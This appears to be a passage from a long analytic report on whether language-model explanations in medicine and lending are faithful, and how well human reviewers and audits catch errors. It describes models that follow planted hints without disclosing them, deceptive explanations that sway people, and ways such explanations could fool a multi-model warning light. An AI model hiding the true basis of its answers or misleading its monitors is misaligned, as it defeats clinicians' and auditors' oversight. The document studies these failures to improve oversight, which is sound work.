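An oncologist with a 75-year-old patient can open the best-matching study, see that it enrolled nobody over 65, and give it less weight. A psychiatrist using the other program sees only the ranking. In a third example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because clinicians can't tell which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. Failing software for that reason comes close to requiring a faithful explanation.

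A conventional database program can be designed to rank drugs by the studies it finds and then print those studies, so that the stated basis is the real one. A language model might instead favour a drug because of something it learned in training, and then cite studies that support the choice. The oncologist could see the same list, studies and warnings in either case.

A company selling language models to doctors has a strong reason to seek the exemption. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed for the article, said that most generative tools on the market keep to areas that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative work or follow-up under established guidelines. A model that draws on general training data may still not qualify for the exemption, because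 the FDA treats software as a device if it bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

For generative products that do count as devices, the FDA is considering a safeguard that would test how well the product performs, whereas the exemption relies on a clinician to assess each recommendation. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that doesn't set policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's main idea as a competency assessment modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Developers would run benchmark tests and then confirm the results clinically, for example by running the product in the background of real care. The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should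 the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons language models give for medical answers affect those answers. They used three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) and 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED", asked the model the question again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed.

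By this test, only about 10% of the steps had a causal effect on the answer. At that rate, a model that gave five reasons for each answer would give, on average, one that mattered for every two answers.

But the test removes evidence from the question, and the model then reasons again from what is left. The test therefore shows whether the model needed a piece of evidence given the rest of the question, not whether the model used it. One of the study's questions describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. These findings point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. If the silver hair is redacted, the other clues still point to the same diagnosis. A model could use all four clues and report them truthfully, and the test could still find no causal steps. The late payment and high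 card use in the invented credit model had the same problem. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence, and suggest removing several at once.

They see further evidence of unfaithfulness in the answers that did change. Removing a step was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, by 28 percentage points for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 4 for Claude, though only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant. They take this to mean that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. However, all three models were 1 to 5 points less accurate after the removals, so harmful changes must have outnumbered helpful ones. ChatGPT's correction rate also comes from only eight questions, because it had answered the other 92 correctly. The models probably also had lower confidence in their wrong answers, and almost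 any edit can change a low-confidence answer.

The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence that the reasons were false. But it does mean that a doctor who discovers that a cited finding was a recording error shouldn't assume the model would have answered differently without that finding.

### Planted hints

Afolabi and colleagues' hint experiment avoids the problem of redundant clues, because the researchers added an influence of their own and checked whether the explanation disclosed it. They appended a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. The results were:

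| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Most of these answers were clearly due to the hint, since in 72% to 82% of cases the model had given a different answer without it and switched to the hinted option. In those cases, an explanation that cites only medical findings leaves out the main cause of the answer. Claude was more open about the hint than the other models, but followed it at least as often. A doctor who read its disclosure could still discount the answer.

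When the hint was correct, all three models scored 99% or 100%. Some of those answers were right only because of the hint, and a hospital could not detect this by checking recommendations against patients' eventual diagnoses.

In another experiment, the models first saw three worked examples in which option B was always correct. This had hardly any effect, and they wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answers, and they were right to omit it because it had hardly influenced them. An auditor therefore has to measure whether a cue changed the answers before faulting an explanation for omitting it.

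The hints were unusually blunt, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be unsurprising that models trained to follow instructions complied. Medical records contain subtler hints, such as a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. A model may be right to give weight to the referring doctor's opinion, but its explanation should mention this. Otherwise the specialist may count the same opinion twice, first in the letter and again in a recommendation that looks independent.

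The study detected mentions of the hint by searching for set word patterns. The results agreed with human judgments on a sample, but the search could have missed subtle acknowledgements. Barez and colleagues cite one paper arguing that measured faithfulness depends on the classifier used, and another arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to look for evidence supporting option B, and that evidence might then contribute to the answer. An explanation that cited the evidence but omitted the hint would still fail Barez and colleagues' condition that it disclose every critical cause.

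### What physicians and laypeople noticed

Five physicians and ten laypeople also rated the three models' replies to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. The physicians clearly preferred some models to others, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople gave all three models similarly favourable ratings for trustworthiness and for how easy the advice was to understand and act on.

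Physicians and laypeople sometimes rated individual replies differently. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Laypeople put more trust in the Gemini replies that physicians considered more accurate. The samples were small, and the laypeople were mostly young Europeans, so the results may not apply to patients in general.

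Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but readers can't judge faithfulness from a reply alone, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. The rating closest to faithfulness was a flag for errors that a reply had silently corrected, which physicians raised in only 0.7% to 3.3% of their ratings. On the exam questions, the same models' explanations had concealed the influence of hints far more often, though a reader might have found those explanations coherent.

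### Do right answers come with worse reasons?

A correct recommendation might seem to be evidence that the reasons behind it are real. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, report the opposite relationship. They gave 150 MedQA questions to six models and calculated three measures:

- **Explanation Stability Index.** The model answers the same question ten times. The index is the average similarity in meaning between its explanations, across all 45 pairs of runs.
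- **Causal Faithfulness Score.** The model names the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers remove each one from the question in turn, and the score is the share of removals that change the answer.
- **Perturbation Stability Score.** GPT-4o-mini rewrites the question in three ways without changing its clinical content. The score is the share of rewrites that get the same answer as the original.

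Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time on average, with rates of 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was incorrect. Incorrect answers changed more often than correct ones in all six models, though the difference for OpenBioLLM could easily have been chance. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. They compare this to a student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium, and who gets the right answer without noticing the finding that matters.

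Their other results seem to support this. Faithfulness scores were lower for models that gave the same answer more consistently (a correlation of −0.47) and higher for harder questions (+0.41).

Two simpler explanations would also account for this pattern. An easy exam question may contain several clues to the right answer, so removing any one of them doesn't change the model's answer. When a model is uncertain, its answer may change after any edit, which makes all its stated reasons look causal. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question 60% of the time and one alternative the rest of the time. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if nobody edits the question. If it gives its usual answer 95% of the time, they will disagree less than 10% of the time.

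Bolla and colleagues' own results allow a rough check. A rewrite keeps every clinical detail, so ideally it should never change the answer:

| Model | Correct answers | Answer changed when a cited concept was removed | Answer changed when the question was reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
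| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited, so their faithfulness scores may reflect little more than how easily their answers change. The evidence that cited concepts mattered is clearest for DeepSeek. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question, while removing a concept alters only part of it. Some figures also differ slightly between the paper's tables and its text.

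The paper's worked example has the same weakness. A newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the mother took lithium during pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini attributed the symptoms to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and three of the five concepts it cited counted as causal. But two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own conclusions. Neither appears by name in the published summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. One of the three rewrites also changed the model's answer to this question, so the answer was unstable to begin with.

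A better control would remove details that the model had not cited. If this changed the answer as often as removing cited details did, a doctor could not use the list of cited concepts to learn what the answer depended on. The researchers could then compare correct and incorrect answers that were equally stable. Until someone does this, the claim that correct answers tend to have less faithful reasons remains unproven.

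A weaker claim is well supported: a right answer is no evidence that the stated reasons produced it. The results with correct hints show this without relying on removals. Repeating the question doesn't help much in checking the stated reasons, because a model can follow the same shortcut every time.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting an answer because two models agree on it. On average, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. (This is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one in common score 1/9, or about 11%.) The warning is sensible, but the low overlap is poor evidence that two models reached an answer by different routes, because a single model's concepts overlapped by only about 3% to 14% when it answered the same question again. Either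 the measure treats the same concept as different when the wording changes, or the models give new reasons each time.

### Later models and real patients

Newer versions have replaced all three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, and some of Bolla and colleagues' models are small. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026) tests 14 models, a wider range that includes closed commercial models and models trained specifically to reason. It uses four medical benchmarks, 30 types of edit and about 364,000 answers to edited questions. Its main measure is whether the written reasoning reflects clinically meaningful edits to the question, which should be less vulnerable to redundant clues. For example, if an edit changes a patient's potassium level, the reasoning should reflect the new level even if the diagnosis stays the same.

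The study concludes that the visible reasoning was "largely decorative" across the models. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original correct answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the edits seldom justified a different answer. Of the answers that the edits made wrong, the clinicians judged between 17.3% and 33.3% to be clinically harmful, and agreed on 13.3%. The problem therefore persisted in the 2025 models, though none of these studies covers models released since August 2026.

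Exam questions are also very different from patient records. Exam writers select the relevant facts and make sure that one option is right. A real record may contain years of notes, some of them outdated or contradictory, and comes with no list of possible answers. A diagnosis might appear in 20 notes, so redacting one of them would be even less informative than redacting a clue in an exam. But a record also contains much more irrelevant material that could sway a model. Afolabi and colleagues propose testing whether models notice realistic faults, such as contradictory vital signs or information merged from two patients.

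The October 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It recommends extending removal tests from multiple-choice answers to the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors draw up. It also argues that evaluators should measure faithfulness by changing the inputs, since they can't score it from the output alone.

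### What a clinician can still check

"Basis" in the fourth criterion can mean either what produced a recommendation or what supports it. If a model writes its explanation after reaching an answer, a clinician can review only the support. This may be enough for the law's purpose of having clinicians rely on their own judgment. If a guideline recommends a drug for patients with certain characteristics, and the record shows that this patient has them, the drug may be a good choice whatever led the model to recommend it.

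Developers can make this kind of support easy to check. *EviGen* (2026) describes a system whose explanations consist of five factors, each with a reference to a note in the patient's record, a quotation from that note, and brief reasoning. Simple software confirms that the note exists and that the quotation matches it exactly. GPT-4o then checks the reasoning for consistency, using the explanation but not the record. Matching quotations tests only whether the explanation is consistent with the record, like the résumé checks in the hiring audit, though the paper calls these checks an evaluation of faithfulness.

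*From principles to practice* makes a similar proposal for generative clinical AI in general. It recommends treating explainability as tracing and verifying statements, by linking them to sources and timestamps and keeping retrieved text separate from what the model wrote. This fits the FDA's chemotherapy example, in which the oncologist can open the studies.

Each of these checks leaves something out. Suppose a model recommends antidepressant A over antidepressant B, partly because B can lower a patient's sodium level. The psychiatrist could check the explanation as follows:

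| Statement in the explanation | How to check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's sodium was low on March 3 | Look up the laboratory result | A normal result from last week |
| The guideline prefers A if sodium is low | Open the cited version | A newer version, or a guideline that disagrees |
| The patient meets the guideline's criteria | Compare each criterion with the record | A criterion that the explanation left out |
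| Low sodium was why the model chose A | Change the sodium value and rerun the model several times | Effects that appear only in combination with other facts |

The psychiatrist can do the first three checks with the record and the guidelines. The last requires control over the model's inputs, so it is better suited to the developer, the hospital or an auditor.

Omissions are the main danger in the first three, because a model that has already reached an answer can cite only the true facts that support it. If the explanation quotes the low sodium result and leaves out the later normal one, every quotation will still match the record. A separate program could reduce this risk by displaying all the sodium results with their dates and by checking each drug's warnings against the whole record, not just the facts the model cited.

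The psychiatrist could also ask the model what would make B the better choice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes a faithful explanation, in which the cited facts support the model's current answer, from a valid counterfactual, which identifies a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. If the model replies that a normal sodium level would favour B, the psychiatrist can judge whether that makes medical sense and look for a more recent sodium result. The reply doesn't prove that the model would switch to B if the level were normal.

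Even when a decision isn't urgent, a psychiatrist who has to search the whole record for omitted facts may take nearly as long to review the recommendation as to make the decision unaided. In its examples, the FDA assumes that clinicians have enough time to assess the studies, but a program's developer has little control over how many patients a clinic books each hour.

Even a thorough review of each case would miss some influences. Suppose treatments A and B suit 200 patients equally well, and the model recommends A for 180 of them because a promotional article keeps appearing in its searches. Each psychiatrist who checks the cited trials and the patient's record will find that A is a reasonable choice. As with the postcode in the loan example, only an audit across many cases could expose the pattern.

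## What human reviewers catch when the recommendation is wrong

Hospitals and banks seldom know which recommendations were wrong when their staff approved them, so their records don't reliably show how many errors reviewers catch. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors in the recommendations. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences has done so in two randomised trials with physicians.

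### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians saw six error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

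Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. A second score covered only the diagnosis the physician thought most likely, with half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*:

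| Score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the damage, because they include the three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole raw gap of 14.4 points in the second score came from the other three cases, where the gap must have been about 29 points. The physicians who received wrong advice would then have scored roughly 62% on those cases, assuming the cases were of average difficulty. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so scores among those who read the wrong recommendations may have fallen by about 41 points.

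However, some of the gap may not be due to automation bias. The trial had no group without AI, and the comparison group received error-free advice. Suppose physicians working alone would have scored 75% on the three cases. The errors would then account for only 13 of the 28 points between the groups' scores of about 90% and 62%. The other 15 points would come from good advice that only the comparison group received, so physicians who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have scored 15 points lower than that group.

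An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues first measured clinicians without AI, and they got 73.0% of diagnoses right, McKnight's Senior Living reported. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3, nearly four times as much. So wrong advice can leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. An editorial published with the study warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably make such errors worse, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

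Experience helps, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

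| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestions were good. A hospital that checked its radiologists' accuracy only in those cases would therefore not know that some were more than twice as likely as others to catch a mistake.

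Reviewers probably see far fewer errors at work than in these experiments, where 30% to 50% of the recommendations were wrong. A reviewer who has just caught one error may look harder for the next, so reviewers could well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. But a physician who will see the patient again has more reason to be careful than one taking part in an experiment.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which notes came from consultations that used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the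 trial had no planted errors, so it couldn't measure how physicians respond to a bad recommendation, and a few harmful changes among many ordinary notes would be hard to detect this way.

In the 2025 trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still missed many errors, so a training certificate doesn't prove that oversight is effective. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

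### A traffic light beside the recommendation

In the second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 AI-trained physicians who again diagnosed six cases, this time with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Every participant received wrong advice on three cases. Half of them also saw two cues whenever they opened the advice:

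- **An accuracy cue.** This gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect errors.
- **A warning for the particular case.** Three language models from different families rated the recommendation, and the physician saw the average rating as a number and as a coloured light.

The registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2026), sets out how the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it reached that level but was less than 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with the standard caution. If the benchmark accuracy were 80%, ratings such as these would produce the three colours:

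| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 40% | 70% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 45% | 82% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, but the comparison is loose because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The interval also includes gains too small to matter much. Both groups received good advice on the other three cases, so cues that made physicians reject good advice as well would have lowered their scores. The gain is therefore some evidence that the cues helped physicians tell good advice from bad, rather than just making them more suspicious of all advice.

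The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. A hospital that displayed only the benchmark accuracy would be relying on a cue that the trial did not test on its own. Benchmark accuracy is the same for every patient, so it is hard to see how a physician could use it to decide which of six recommendations to distrust.

An average gain doesn't show which errors still got through, but the formula suggests which would be hardest to stop. In the middle row of the table, two models rate the recommendation as certainly right and the third gives it a low rating. The third may be the only one that has detected the error, but averaging the ratings produces an orange light, which a fairly good recommendation would also get. When two ratings are 100%, the light turns red only if the third is below 40%. If all three models make the same mistake, the light is green and the warning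 system makes the error more convincing.

Errors may also have been easier to flag in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so other language models were not particularly likely to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT gets a diagnosis wrong by itself, other models may get it wrong too. They learn from much the same medical literature, and pairs of models usually agreed in the exam experiments by Bolla and colleagues. A better test would use ChatGPT's own errors and report separately how many of them received each warning colour.

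According to the registry entry, a physician earned 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one, but only 1 for each plausible diagnosis on the list, 1 for each correct finding for or against it, and up to 1 for each of three next steps. A physician who recognised that the advice was doubtful but still chose the wrong diagnosis would have scored poorly. In practice, that physician might order another test and catch the error a day later, so the score may understate the value of the warning.

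### When a step-by-step explanation helps

The reasons that reviewers usually see with a recommendation could expose an error or make it more persuasive. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, participants shown biased predictions were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a better result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different forms. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in place:

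| Advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. This is plausible because a radiologist who reads a wrong description of a mass can look at the scan and see the error, whereas a diagnosis alone gives them nothing to check.

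But the radiologists with step-by-step reasoning also received slightly better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis and 13 when it ranked five. For example, it correctly diagnosed a woman's melanoma that had spread from her eye to other organs when it reasoned step by step, but left melanoma out of its list of five. Some of the gain could have come from cases like this one, where radiologists only had to follow the advice. The one-case advantage over the single-diagnosis format is too small to account for all of the 7.2-point difference between those two groups, unless it also made the radiologists trust the advice more.

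The gain from step-by-step reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for how long radiologists took and for the length of the advice and the answers. That adjustment may be too harsh, since an explanation could help by making people read more and think for longer. If so, a busy department would need to provide the time as well as the explanation.

GPT-4's explanations in this experiment were not meant to mislead. When a system makes an honest mistake, its explanation may include the false step, as in the loan example, where it cites somebody else's debt, but a successful deceptive explanation has no false step that the reader could recognise.

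### Deceptive explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested honest and deceptive AI explanations on 1,192 Americans recruited online. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia statements. Each person rated 20 items from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, and the person could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict ("This is FALSE"), while others also saw a reason.

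The researchers had used GPT-3, an older language model, to write the reasons. They prompted it to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for both true and false statements, then selected the most relevant results and checked them. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported the claim with details of a nationwide bus tour, including one city on its route.

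For news headlines, ratings moved as follows:

| Deceptive feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | Up 0.71 points | Down 1.72 points |
| Further change when the verdict had a reason | Up 0.32 points | Down 0.72 points |

The system's wrong verdicts persuaded participants even without a reason, and adding one increased the effect, measured on a five-point scale, by more than 40%. When the system explained a wrong verdict, participants had more confidence in false headlines and less in true ones than when it gave the verdict alone.

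Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations shifted ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as with fake news. The rating scale may also explain the difference. If someone already rates a true headline 4 out of 5, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only 1 point, but a deceptive one can lower it by 3. The researchers hadn't registered the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations in advance. The comparison between explanations and bare verdicts is better evidence that the explanations themselves were persuasive, because both kinds of feedback pushed people in the same direction.

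Some of the traits that might seem protective weren't. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking showed no significant resistance to deceptive feedback. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic became more likely than others to believe a false headline with a deceptive explanation. (This was their own estimate of their knowledge, which may say more about confidence than expertise.)

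Deceptive explanations about false headlines were less convincing when their conclusions wouldn't have followed even if everything in them were true. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That could help a loan officer reject an explanation that doesn't support refusing a loan. It wouldn't help a psychiatrist whose software reports a low sodium result but omits a later normal one, because the argument is valid but leaves out a fact.

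The experiment is weak evidence about professional reviewers. The participants judged isolated claims on topics they might know nothing about, for a small payment and with no consequences for errors. A loan officer has the applicant's bank statements, knows the bank's policy and may have to defend the decision to a manager. A physician can examine the patient. Professionals also see many recommendations from one system and may learn where it tends to fail, whereas these participants saw 20 unrelated items.

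The study also mislabels at least one trivia statement. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The main results concern headlines, so this mistake doesn't undermine them directly, but anyone using the trivia data should check the labels.

The physician trials show that trained professionals also accept wrong advice. They don't measure how much worse professionals would do if the system chose its explanations to mislead them. But an explanation can hide a fault without being false or deceptive. In the UK credit experiment, people missed bad refusals more often when they saw the lender's true rule.

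### Auditors who accept an AI's findings

Auditors are human reviewers too, and many now get help from AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied 71 students who tested a conversational shopping agent for harmful or misleading answers. Each student had two 12-minute sessions, one with AI help and one without, and about half started with the AI-assisted session. Most had never done this kind of testing.

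Three AI tools supported the assisted session. One proposed messages that might provoke a failure, such as a question about which supplements could replace a diabetic parent's medication. Another flagged possible failures in the conversation and gave each a category and risk level. The third drafted the audit report. The students could edit or reject anything the tools produced.

The tools appeared to make the students more productive. The average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of strategies. But the students judged for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and no independent expert checked the conversations. Some of the increase could therefore have come from the tools changing what students counted as a success. Students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical risk in the assisted session, compared with 14% in the unassisted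 one.

Most students kept the tools' assessments. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the student's final category matched the detector's in 264 (96%) of those. The risk rating matched in 81%. The drafting tool was available for 160 reports, and students submitted 150 of them without changing a word. One student admitted that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

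The 96% is hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias, for two reasons. Nobody planted errors in the detector's output, so students may have agreed with it because it was right. They also accepted its overall verdict much less often than its categories. The detector reported failures in 275 exchanges, but the students recorded only 51 successful attacks, so they didn't record a success in at least 224 of the exchanges it flagged. Several students complained that the tool raised false alarms. They may have dismissed many of its alarms but left its category in the form because changing it seemed pointless.

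The records would be troubling in either case, because a manager who received an unedited audit report couldn't tell whether the auditor had thought about it carefully or not at all. Park and colleagues recommend that the record show which parts an AI system produced and what the auditor changed. This wouldn't show whether an auditor who changed nothing had agreed after careful thought or was indifferent, but it would stop a firm from presenting the detector's finding as an independent human judgment.

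Both the shopping agent and the tools ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. If the model couldn't recognise a certain kind of failure in its own answers, the detector might well miss it too, and so might a student who relied on the detector. Four professionals who reviewed the results raised a similar concern about auditing tools in general, and wanted to evaluate the tools as well as the target. The study's conditions were also far from those of a regulated audit. Students with 12 minutes and no responsibility for the outcome have little reason to rewrite an adequate draft, compared with a qualified auditor who signs a report.

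### Keeping the reviewer's judgment in use

Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think with from help that replaces their thinking. The tool that suggested attacks mostly gave material. Students still had to choose an attack and see what happened. Their own attacks succeeded more often in the assisted session than in the unassisted one (12.9% against 4.4%), perhaps because they had picked up ideas. Some also said they began to imitate the suggestions, so this kind of help can narrow people's thinking too. The detector and the drafting tool gave students a finished judgment, which they could leave unchanged with no effort.

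This supports Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", which Park and colleagues cite. Such a system offers evidence for and against several hypotheses, and the person reaches the conclusion. In the loan example, an officer might first see the credit file, the bank statements and any missing register checks, and record a provisional decision before seeing the agent's advice. An officer who then changed the decision would have to explain why, and an auditor could count how often the advice changed a decision and check whether the change was for the better.

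If the officer has to work through every file before seeing the advice, the bank loses much of the time it hoped to save by using an agent. It could reserve this procedure for a random sample and for the cases where an error would do most harm. The random sample is important because a system that selects cases for careful review can also make mistakes.

The results with radiologists suggest that presenting more hypotheses isn't enough. A list of five possible diagnoses, the format closest to Miller's idea, gave no significant benefit, while a single diagnosis with detailed reasoning did. However, the first diagnosis on the list was less accurate than the single diagnosis, and the list was ranked by likelihood, so radiologists could treat the top item as a recommendation. The experiment didn't test a format that presents evidence without ranking the answers.

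The traffic light takes less of reviewers' time because it directs their attention to the doubtful cases. It has the best trial evidence of these remedies, but also the most obvious weakness against a deceptive system. The light depends on other models' ratings of the recommendation, and an explanation written to convince a physician may also sway those ratings. Giving those models the patient's record without the explanation would make them harder to mislead, although they would still miss anything the record leaves out.

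### What an audit and a reviewer catch between them

Whether audits and human review each catch what the other misses depends on which errors remain after the audit. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

Suppose a bank's agent would make 40 bad recommendations a month, and an audit leads the bank to fix a fault that causes 20 of them. If loan officers catch half of the remaining 20, the audit and the officers' review together stop 30. But the remaining errors may be the ones with persuasive explanations, and if officers catch only a fifth of those, the total falls to 24.

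The bank could easily predict 30 and get 24, even if it had tested its officers properly. Suppose 20 of the 40 bad recommendations have clumsy explanations and 20 have persuasive ones, and officers catch 16 of the clumsy group but only 4 of the persuasive group. In a test on all 40, the officers catch 20, or exactly half. What the audit adds then depends on which 20 it removes:

| What the audit stops | What officers catch afterwards | Total stopped |
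|---|---|---|
| 20 with persuasive explanations | 16 of 20 | 36 |
| 10 of each kind | 10 of 20 | 30 |
| 20 with clumsy explanations | 4 of 20 | 24 |

In every row, the audit stops half of the errors and the officers have the same ability. In the bottom row, the audit and the officers tend to find the same errors, so together they stop only 4 more than either would alone. An audit that asks people to judge whether explanations seem reasonable will probably have results close to the bottom row's, because the same things would persuade both the auditors and the loan officers. Counterfactual tests should do better, since they don't depend on whether the explanation is convincing.

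The two catch rates in this example, a half and a fifth, are plausible. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced ones rated 19.8% correctly. These figures show only that catch rates in this range occur among professionals, because they compare readers with different experience, not clumsy and persuasive explanations.

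An audit can also make reviewers less careful. If the bank handles 1,000 applications a month and the audit removes 20 of the 40 bad recommendations, officers will see 20 errors in the remaining 980, or about one in 49. Long runs of sound advice and the news that the agent has passed an audit both give officers good reason to trust it. If a weaker audit stops only 8 of the 40 errors, and officers relax as a result and catch a quarter of the other 32, the audit and the officers together stop 16 errors, fewer than the 20 that officers would have caught without the audit.

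None of the experiments described here tested an audit and human review together on a deceptive agent in a regulated workplace. The physician trials measured review without an audit, Danry and colleagues gave laypeople deceptive explanations, and Park and colleagues studied auditors with no reviewer after them. A firm would have to measure for itself how often its audit and reviewers together catch wrong recommendations.

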